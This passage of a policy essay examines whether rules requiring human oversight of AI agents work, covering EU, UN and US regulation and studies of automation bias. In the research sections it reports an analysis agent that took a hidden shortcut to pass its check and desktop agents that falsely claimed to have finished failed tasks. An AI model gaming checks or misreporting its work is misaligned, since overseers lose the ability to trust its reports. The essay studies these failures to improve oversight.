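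### The case for letting some autonomy move

Some displacement is useful because one place can test autonomy while others wait for the results. The US railway agency lacked data on one-person crews partly because so few American trains ran with them. If every state required a doctor to approve every prescription renewal, a company could still compare its software with doctors' decisions, but nobody would learn what happens to patients when doctors stop checking. Other states can learn from Utah's results without exposing their own patients to the trial.

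This argument holds only if the place that hosts the test collects and publishes the evidence. California required companies to report crashes and how often a safety driver had to take over from the software. Arizona required no such reports in 2016, so the public learned less from each mile of testing there. The people who bear the risk also deserve a say. Utah's patients choose to use the renewal system, but pedestrians in Tempe never agreed to take part in Uber's tests.

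Good evidence from one place may also be a poor guide to another. A self-driving car that does well on Tempe's wide, dry streets could still struggle with San Francisco's hills and fog. An invoice agent's record would probably transfer better, if fraudsters in both places use the same tricks.

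## Rules and agreements that reach across borders

A government has little power over an invoice firm that moves its AI agent abroad, but it can set terms for serving customers at home. It can also inspect foreign products when they arrive, as port inspectors do with ships, or agree on a minimum standard with other governments. American states face the same problem when firms move between them, but Congress can impose a single rule on all states.

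### Duties that follow the customer

The EU AI Act binds any provider that sells a covered system in the EU, wherever the provider has its offices. It also binds foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use there. Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, a foreign provider must appoint a representative there whom regulators can question. If an Indian company's system ranks job applicants for a German employer, both companies will have oversight duties from December 2027.

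The European Commission is already using other parts of the Act to question American developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards. The newsletter also summarises an open letter urging the EU to use fines and removal from the market if necessary. The signatories warn that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU needs its own way to check.

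Removal from the European market is a serious threat to OpenAI, but less so to a company with little to lose there. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition database from photos on the internet. French, Italian and Greek authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, replied that EU data protection law didn't apply to it. A small invoice service abroad could make the same argument, but the European customers who deploy it couldn't, which is a good reason to give deployers duties too.

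### The Brussels effect

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford used the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread beyond the EU. Sometimes a company follows the EU rule everywhere because one version of its product is cheaper than two. Bradford set out five conditions for this, and human oversight of agents meets only some of them:

| Condition | Does oversight of agents meet it? |
|---|---|
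| A large market | Yes, the EU has about 450 million people |
| The capacity to write and enforce rules | Uncertain, since the technical standards are late and supervisors may lack expertise |
| Strict rules | Partly, since the Act requires "effective" oversight but leaves out most agents |
| A target that can't leave | Yes for hiring in Germany, less so for bookkeeping |
| A product that is costly to split by region | Rarely for approval steps |

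Apple's response to two EU rules illustrates the last condition. The EU required phones to use a common charging port, and Apple changed the iPhone's port worldwide in 2023, since making two kinds of phone would have been expensive. When another EU law made Apple allow rival app stores, it opened the iPhone to them in 2024, at first only in the EU, which was possible because software can check where a customer is.

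A company can limit an approval step to one region even more easily than it can an app store. Suppose an invoice firm pays 100,000 invoices a month, a fifth of them for European customers. Extending human review to the other 80,000, at $1.50 each, would cost $120,000 a month, while switching it off for those customers costs almost nothing. As with the city's purchasing conditions, a stop button or a better log is more likely to spread than human review.

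Siegmann and Anderljung, who studied the draft AI Act in 2022, thought large American technology companies would probably extend parts of the EU's rules for high-risk systems to other countries. That is plausible for the rules on design and documentation, but much less so for a German employer's duty to give a recruiter training and time for oversight, because that duty falls on each employer separately.

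EU rules can also spread because other governments copy them. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires human supervision of "high-impact" AI, although the government promised at least a year without fines. A company can't avoid a copied rule by changing a regional setting, but the copy may be weaker than the original.

### What port inspectors do

A shipowner can register a ship in a country with lenient rules, but other countries can still inspect it when it docks in their ports. Under this system, called port state control, inspectors board foreign ships, check their certificates, equipment and crew, and look more closely if something seems wrong. They can detain a ship until the owner fixes a dangerous fault, and refuse entry to ships with repeated violations.

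European countries and Canada coordinate these inspections under an agreement signed in Paris in 1982. Their inspectors carry out roughly 17,000 inspections a year and find at least one fault in about half. In recent years they have detained the ship in about 4% of inspections, or around 700 times a year. Inspectors deliberately visit risky ships more often, so the detention rate doesn't measure how dangerous the average ship is or how much safer inspections make ships.

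The agreement helps against flags of convenience in two ways. Inspectors hold a ship to the relevant safety conventions even if its flag country never joined them. They also rank flags by past detentions and inspect ships under badly ranked flags more often. An owner who wants few delays therefore has a reason to choose a well-run open register, which may partly explain why Liberia and the Marshall Islands do well.

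Port control is weaker at checking crews. The inspector compares the number of people on board with the minimum in the ship's papers, but the flag country sets that minimum. The inspector can also read the records of working hours, but researchers at the World Maritime University reported in 2020 that crews commonly adjust these records to look compliant. That makes reading the records another hollow check, and the inspector sees the ship for only a few hours.

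### A port for agents

Companies whose services AI agents depend on could require human oversight. Apple or Google, for example, could refuse an app whose agent spends money without the user's confirmation. This would protect people who use agents on their phones but wouldn't cover an agent that handles invoices in a web browser. Both companies also promote their own assistants, so they would be inspecting their competitors' products.

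A cloud provider could cut off an agent entirely, but it usually can't tell whether a person approved a particular action. A blocked customer could also switch providers or run a small model on its own computers.

Payment networks are the closest equivalent to a port, because an agent can't pay a supplier without one. Since 2019, EU law has generally required payers to prove that they authorised an electronic payment, for example with a phone and a fingerprint. A bank may skip this check for online payments of up to €30, until the skipped payments total €100 or number five in a row. The European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority reported in 2024 that card payment fraud was about ten times as common when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the check may not apply. Cross-border payments are also riskier for other reasons, so the check explains only part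 of the difference.

A similar rule for agents would make it almost impossible to skip the approval step, wherever the agent runs. In the two-firm game, the chance of catching a firm with no approval step would be close to one, but catching a clerk who approves everything unread would be no more likely than before, since a fingerprint proves only that someone agreed. The existing law also lets businesses use special payment systems without this check if regulators consider them secure enough, and a rule for invoice agents would have to leave out that exemption.

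Small countries also want some control over AI models entering their markets. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wants to require, as a condition of sale, a "kill switch" that would let the government cut off a developer's models in an emergency. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer could refuse and lose very little unless larger countries asked for the same thing.

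### The Paris Call

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Published counts differ because the text stayed open for signature. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

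The signatories of the Paris Call promise a common framework for evaluating the most capable models, a shared public repository of test results and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers promise to disclose known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control. The text contains no deadlines, penalties or agreed limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement lacks effective enforcement. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions.

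The Paris Call mentions "growing autonomy" and "loss of control", but not AI agents or human oversight of them. It uses "oversight" to mean supervision of developers by authorities or independent bodies. Under the shutdown promise, OpenAI could switch off a model that behaved dangerously, but it wouldn't know that an invoice firm's agent was about to send $200,000 to a fraudster, and the invoice firm has made no promises of its own.

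Such a loose promise does not change the profits in the prisoner's dilemma. It could help in an assurance game, because developers that share reports of "AI control incidents" learn more about one another's safeguards. But they would learn nothing about Google or Meta, two of the rivals they most need to trust.

An earlier statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is more direct about human control. Dated 21 September, it declares that AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control". Its 22 original signers include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but nobody from the US or China. Its specific requests cover model testing, incident reports and a possible international institution, so it doesn't set a minimum for supervising agents either.

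### The UN proposal

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do nearly all the work of persuading member states.

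In September, Guterres had already warned of a race to the bottom on AI safety, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said that isolated voluntary pauses that nobody can verify would not solve the problem.

The published outline of the framework doesn't mention human oversight of agents, but participants at the summit urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The next day Guterres told the Security Council that humans must always control life-and-death decisions, and again called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). That demand doesn't cover agents that reject job applicants or pay invoices.

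The Council of Europe's convention on AI, open for signature since 2024, is binding but leaves important choices to the countries that join it. It requires oversight suited to the context and the risks, but lets each country decide how to deal with private companies.

Treaties also apply only to those who join, as the Paris Call does. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, reduced this problem by restricting trade in those chemicals with countries outside it. Every UN member eventually joined, though money for poorer countries and the availability of substitutes also helped. The final round of talks took less than a year, so Guterres's timetable isn't absurd. But similar trade restrictions would be harder to enforce on the work of unsupervised agents, because customs officers can find a cylinder of refrigerant, but a bookkeeping file from an unsupervised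 agent looks like any other file.

Macron has suggested something similar for AI, making agreement to the Paris Call's principles a condition of market access. This would give Google and Meta a strong reason to sign, but it would do little for human oversight unless governments first replaced phrases such as "where appropriate" with requirements an inspector could test.

### One rule for fifty states

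In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. On 11 December 2025 President Trump acted without Congress, issuing an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the states' rules stayed in force.

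Court results have been modest so far. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports that the Justice Department supported the AI company xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law against tools that turn ordinary photos into fake nudes. On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the main reasons were that xAI had waited three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm. The ruling therefore offers little guidance on whether a law requiring human review would survive a similar challenge.

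Congress has considered two broader approaches. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. California's SB 947 governs employers who use AI, so the draft probably wouldn't bar it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. How much human oversight the September draft would remove depends on how it defines an AI law.

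Congress appears to have passed neither draft by early December 2026. Any bill left unfinished will have to start again in the new Congress in January. That Congress will have different leaders because Democrats won both chambers in November, and Trump could still veto any bill it passes.

A national rule can be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Suppose one state has 1,000 automated dismissals a year and requires a person to review them all, while the other states have 9,000 and require no reviews. Congress then requires employers to review one dismissal in ten:

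| Federal law | Reviews in the strict state | Reviews elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| One in ten, as a floor | 1,000 | 900 | 1,900 |
| One in ten, as a ceiling | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| State laws overridden, no national minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ceiling produces no more reviews than no federal law would, and a ceiling of one in twenty would halve the number of reviews. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate for a floor. The 2024 train crew rule is closer to a ceiling, because the railway agency says the rule overrides state crew laws.

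With a ceiling, employers learn one procedure instead of fifty, and none of them gains by moving work from a strict state to a lenient one. But a ceiling also stops states from trying stricter rules, and a weak one would be hard to correct as agents take on more work. Congress could allow exceptions, as the Clean Air Act does by letting California seek federal permission for stricter car standards. California got these permissions for decades, until Congress cancelled several of them in 2025.

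## Whether a required human makes outcomes safer

A national minimum would have more people check automated decisions, but the public gains only if those people correct more mistakes than they cause by overruling an agent that was right. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 200 of them wrong. If its reviewers catch 60% of the mistakes and wrongly reverse 1% of the correct decisions, they fix 120 mistakes and add 98. If a better model gets only 50 decisions wrong, the same reviewers fix 30 mistakes and add about 100, so the service would be more accurate without them.

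Critics of mandates also argue that having a reviewer can lead an organisation to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected as too risky. When that system fails, the reviewer may be blamed for something they couldn't control. And where a machine is safer than a person, waiting for human supervision can lead to deaths.

### What researchers had found by 2024

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents, including 23 laws or bills. Some restricted only decisions that software makes alone, while others demanded "meaningful" human review. Green concluded that people can't reliably do what these policies expect, so an agency can buy a faulty system, justify it by pointing to the official who signs off on its decisions, and blame that official when something goes wrong. The argument is plausible, but nobody knows how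 many agencies would have rejected a system if they couldn't have put a person in charge of it.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

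Whether combining people and AI improved results depended on which was better at the task alone. In one set of experiments, AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment. This is a problem for oversight rules because firms tend to give agents the work that agents do well, where requiring a human may make results worse.

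Doctors showed a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. However, the cases already included the relevant facts, so the trial did not test the work of examining a patient to find them.

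### Whether the newer experiments agree

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with an almost entirely new set of studies. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 comparisons. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong, but the results follow the same pattern as the earlier analysis.

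Most of these experiments didn't test a person checking an agent's finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) did in *Looks Fine to Me*, where they gave 36 people six programming tasks and a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed just 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a firm can't find its weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

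Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came right after an obvious failure, but one in eleven when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the real drop could be much smaller.

Better displays haven't solved the problem either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology company judge answers from a web-search agent, half of which were wrong. A new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with a green tick beside each requirement the agent believed it had met. Participants' accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. But the published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came entirely from rejecting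 fewer correct ones. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6).

Automation bias also affects professionals in their own field. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a grade of 5 out of 10 and a list of which answers were correct. The fair grade was either 8 or 2. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who believed an AI had given it ended up an average of 1.59 points from the fair grade, compared with 1.39 points for those who believed a colleague had. The researchers report a difference of 22%, although these raw averages differ by about 14%. When the 5 was too generous, it made no clear difference whether teachers believed it came from an AI or a colleague.

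This is worrying for the hiring agent, because its harmful mistakes are the ones where it judges applicants too harshly. The teachers' grades also stayed well over a point from the fair grade when the harsh mark came from a colleague, so part of the problem is that people stick too closely to any number they see first.

Training doctors to use AI may not be enough to protect them from its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult a chatbot with planted errors diagnosed significantly worse than those whose chatbot gave correct suggestions. Experience also helps only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time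 when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

Oversight also depends on how much effort a correction takes. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Clerks probably refuse fewer bad payments, too, when a form lets them approve with one click but requires a written explanation for a refusal.

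*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) raises further doubt about whether requiring a human improves outcomes. More than 500 consultants, analysts and managers did professional tasks, most of them with one of 13 language models. Stronger models did better work on their own, but the work of people using them didn't improve in the same way. Participants earned a bonus for any grade of 5 or more out of 7, so they had little reason to aim higher. Even so, people can make a good system's work worse by changing it, and a firm wouldn't notice unless it also tested the system alone.

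### How overseers lose their skill

Reviewers may also get worse at their job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. When a machine takes over the routine work, the operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening. The operator still has to step in when the machine fails, which tends to happen in the hardest cases.

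Mitchell and colleagues suspect that this decline can reinforce itself. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the next version may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely.

Their position paper contains no original experiment, and nobody has yet tracked the overseers of AI agents over several years. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish endoscopists before and after their clinics introduced AI that highlights growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the share of patients in whom they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% after. The doctors might have been busier or seen different patients in the second period, so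 the AI may not explain the whole drop.

The coding experiment shows why such a loss would matter. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, although the groups had only seven and six members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Someone who has directed agents for years but stopped programming may therefore be a poor reviewer.

Mitchell and colleagues anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that search engine users judge a page they are given, whereas agent users must authorise actions while the agent's plan is still changing. That makes the user's job harder, but it doesn't prove that their skills must fade. Airline pilots maintain theirs by practising emergencies in simulators, and a firm could similarly have its clerks process some invoices without the agent each week.

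### Overseeing agents in a biology laboratory

In experiments, a reviewer usually sees one finished piece of work. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report, Passi and Singh instead observed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. They describe three kinds of oversight: auditing finished work, monitoring an agent while it runs, and steering it beforehand with instructions and limits.

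An audit caught a mistake that was invisible in the result. The agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly was typical, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The lead researcher found the shortcut only by examining how the agent had worked. An invoice agent could likewise pay the right amount without opening the purchase order, and nobody would notice until an invoice was wrong.

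Such audits can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one geography question.

Monitoring works better when the overseer knows which signs to watch for. In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's legs were on the ground. The researcher plotted the left and right legs, which should alternate as a fly walks, and could quickly see if the analysis had gone badly wrong. But the plot would still look plausible if every label were shifted by one video frame, which can happen when two programming languages that start counting from different numbers are confused.

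Steering an agent involves a different tradeoff. When scientists gave the agent short instructions, it had to guess more of the method, but spelling out every step required them to do much of the thinking they wanted to delegate.

The laboratory is a favourable setting for oversight because its researchers are experts whose job is to find the agents' faults. A clerk with 72 seconds per case would have had little chance of finding the fruit-fly shortcut. Passi and Singh describe cases without reporting catch rates, so their fieldwork explains how oversight fails but can't show how often.

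### Who takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the companies that built or deployed it.

Uber's fatal crash in Tempe is a mixed example. The safety driver could have prevented the crash by looking at the road, but Uber had given one person the tedious task of watching a car that usually drove itself. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

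Blame can also weaken the incentives a rule is meant to create. If a firm dismisses a clerk over a $200,000 fraud that costs it little, it has no reason to give the next clerk more time. Passi and Singh therefore want the people responsible for oversight to have the authority and resources to carry it out.

### When the human may be the weaker part

Driverless cars provide the strongest evidence that a machine can be safer than the person it replaces. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, analysed more than 270 million miles its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026. Fortune reported in November that the cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

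The comparison is between software and human drivers, so it doesn't show that adding a safety driver to a Waymo car would make it more dangerous. The greater risk is that requiring one would delay the switch to self-driving cars. Suppose a law required a safety driver who prevented a quarter of the remaining crashes, but the extra cost sent half of the miles back to ordinary drivers. The supervised cars would have about 7 crashes and the ordinary drivers 50, for a total of 57, compared with 18 without the law. The increase would be smaller if some passengers took a train instead.

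On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, so these incidents don't count as injury crashes. They were still dangerous, because a car that ignores a closure could hit a road worker.

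The incidents also show that every car in a fleet can share the same software fault, whereas if one human driver misreads a closure, others may still get it right. An average based mostly on city driving is also a weak guide to safety on freeways, where Waymo began offering public rides only in late 2025. It is a weak guide to deaths too, because Americans suffer slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles. Human drivers would therefore have caused about three deaths over the distance Waymo analysed, too few for a reliable comparison.

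An attentive safety driver would probably have stopped for the patrol cars. But California dealt with the problem without requiring one. It kept the driverless cars off freeways, while they continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. This preserved most of the safety benefit on city streets, where the evidence for it was strongest.

### What the studies of reviewers leave out

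Defenders of human oversight can reply that researchers have mostly tested bad oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that the field relies heavily on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the outcome. Studies of experts doing realistic work found a much weaker effect or none. The radiologists are a clear exception, so expertise alone doesn't prevent automation bias.

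The experiments may also make reviewers look better than they are. Two-thirds of the coding tasks contained a defect, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. Most real agents fail far less often, and people are worse at finding rare things. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Average accuracy also treats every mistake as equally serious. Take the improved agent from the start of this section, whose reviewers fix 30 mistakes a month and add about 100. If each of the agent's mistakes costs $10,000 and each wrongful reversal costs $100 in delay, the reviewers prevent $300,000 in losses and cause about $10,000. They make the service much safer even though they make it less accurate. This argument supports review where the agent's errors are severe and the reviewer's are minor,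 as with large payments, but not where a reviewer's mistake can also kill someone, as in driving.

A person can be useful for reasons other than accuracy. A rejected job applicant may want to explain a gap in employment that the agent counted against them, and a recruiter can consider facts the agent didn't have. The people affected also need to know who is answerable for the decision. But this review can happen on request after the decision, provided the recruiter can change the result, so nobody has to approve all 4,000 rejections.

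### Alternatives to a mandated human

A regulator could require evidence that an agent is safe, restrict what it can do, or penalise harmful results. For an invoice agent, the requirements might look like this:

| Alternative | Possible rule | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | The agent must stop 98% of 1,000 fake invoices | Frauds that nobody thought to test, and later changes to the agent |
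| Automatic limits | The agent can't pay more than $20,000 a day | Wrong payments below the limit |
| Outcome standards | No more than one payment in 2,000 may be wrong | Losses that nobody reports, and disasters too rare to measure |

Testing before deployment works best for a narrow task. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and that testing long sequences is too expensive for most organisations that use agents. Green proposes a broader review for governments. An agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it. This review could keep out a bad system, but it wouldn't prevent an approved one from making bad decisions after deployment.

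Automatic limits don't depend on a person staying alert, and software can also warn people when an agent seems to be failing. An agent's own report is a poor basis for such a warning. In *CURA* (2026), a study of an agent that operates a desktop computer, 64 of 71 failed runs ended with the agent claiming to have finished the task. The study's alarm instead monitors the agent's actions, and it typically gave 31 steps of warning. But it can't detect a failing agent that behaves just like a successful one, as the fruit-fly agent might have done.

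An outcome standard lets a firm choose the cheapest way to be safe, much as liability does. But it is hard to collect enough evidence about rare harms. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars cause fewer than one death per 200 million miles, a company would need about 600 million miles without a death, more than twice the distance in Waymo's analysis. Until then, regulators have to rely on more frequent events, such as injuries or cars ignoring road closures.

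Human review is therefore most useful for cases these measures miss, particularly unusual actions whose harm would be severe and hard to reverse.

### Conditions for useful review

Reviewers need enough time. In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went to fixing the code, but a caseload that allows only a quick look rules out the longer reviews.

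Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the agent. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary and green ticks can check whether the agent's account is consistent, but not whether it is true. The clerk should see the original invoice and purchase order and, for important cases, record a decision before seeing the agent's, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

Overseers also need real authority to overrule the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that they must know they have this authority and that using it must not harm their careers. A clerk who is allowed to refuse payments, but whose bonus depends on the number processed, loses money by refusing one. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify in advance who can halt an agent or withdraw its access.

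Planted errors can show whether these arrangements work, and can improve them if reviewers learn what they missed. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier work had performed. Some of that gain may have come from practice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss a planted error should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They warn that employers could misuse such monitoring to judge staff, which would give reviewers a reason to look for planted errors instead of real ones.

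The firm should then publish the share of planted errors that its reviewers catch and the share of correct decisions that they wrongly reverse. The agreement rates from Utah's prescription trial can't replace these figures, because a doctor and a system can make the same mistake. Small tests are also too imprecise. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could be from about 46% to 72%, while catching 300 of 500 would narrow the range to between 56% and 64%. Few small firms could run a test of that size every month, but a regulator could pool results from firms that use the same agent and review procedure.

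## Whether oversight rules protect incumbents

A test with 500 planted errors costs about as much for a firm that pays 10,000 invoices a month as for one that pays a million. If the law required such tests, the smaller firm would spend far more on testing per invoice. Critics of oversight mandates worry that such costs protect incumbents (established firms), and that incumbents may support the rules for that reason.

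### How a safety rule can favour large firms

As an illustration, suppose a law requires every invoice firm to employ an oversight team that costs $500,000 a year. A firm with $1 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on the team, while a firm with $5 million spends 10%, which could be its entire profit. Now suppose the law instead requires a person to review one invoice in 100, at $1.50 each:

| | $1 billion firm | $5 million firm |
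|---|---|---|
| Invoices a year, at a fee of $2 | 500 million | 2.5 million |
| Cost of a fixed team | $500,000 (0.05% of revenue) | $500,000 (10%) |
| Cost of reviewing one invoice in 100 | $7.5 million (0.75%) | $37,500 (0.75%) |

The large firm would prefer the fixed team, and the small firm would rather pay per review. The fixed team also gives the public less protection at the large firm, where it matters most, because $500,000 pays for a review of only one in 1,500 of that firm's invoices.

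Real oversight rules combine fixed costs with costs that rise with the volume of work. Documentation, a stop button and a person on watch around the clock cost much the same however much work a firm does. A caseload limit or a second crew member costs more as the number of cases or trains grows. Very small firms are still at a disadvantage, since a firm with 20 cases a day needs a second trained reviewer to cover the first one's holidays.

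The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out competitors. Each large firm gains a lot from a favourable rule, while each customer loses too little to fight it. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where railways carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

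In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. If the cost of the $500,000 team drove out small competitors and let the $1 billion firm charge 1% more without losing customers, the firm would gain $10 million a year.

Workers can benefit from such rules too. A small American coal company claimed that the miners' union and the large mining companies had agreed to impose high wages on the whole industry, which the large companies could afford because they used more machinery. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that such an agreement could violate antitrust law, but that jointly lobbying the government for the same result did not. A union and a large AI company could lobby together for a rule requiring a minimum number of reviewers.

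A required job can also outlast its purpose. Diesel locomotives have no fire to tend, but American railroads still employed firemen on them until a federal arbitration board let the railroads cut most of these jobs in 1963. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* makes a similar complaint about today's crew rule, arguing that it will deter technology that would make trains safer and more efficient. Conductors have an obvious interest in the rule, but they also know more than most people about what goes wrong on a train, so their evidence should be considered alongside evidence from other sources.

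### What happened after the GDPR

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is a useful comparison because it also gave companies of every size new legal and administrative work. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the outside suppliers that websites use to sell advertising, host videos or count visitors. Throughout 2018 they visited more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that appeared to come from France, and recorded each site's suppliers.

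One week after enforcement began in May 2018, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may prefer large suppliers because they offer better products or seem less legally risky. Employers choosing a hiring agent might prefer large providers for the same reasons, which would hurt small providers even if they could easily afford to comply.

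Both changes had disappeared by the end of the year, except in advertising, which was still 6.3% more concentrated. This is only partly reassuring, because a well-enforced rule could have a longer effect. Regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have returned to smaller suppliers because they saw little risk in doing so. The later figures are also less reliable than those from the first week because the study had no clean control group.

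*Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly two million Android apps and found little change in how many contained other companies' tracking software. A few large companies still dominated the tracking. A rule can therefore impose costs on small firms without much changing the behaviour it targets.

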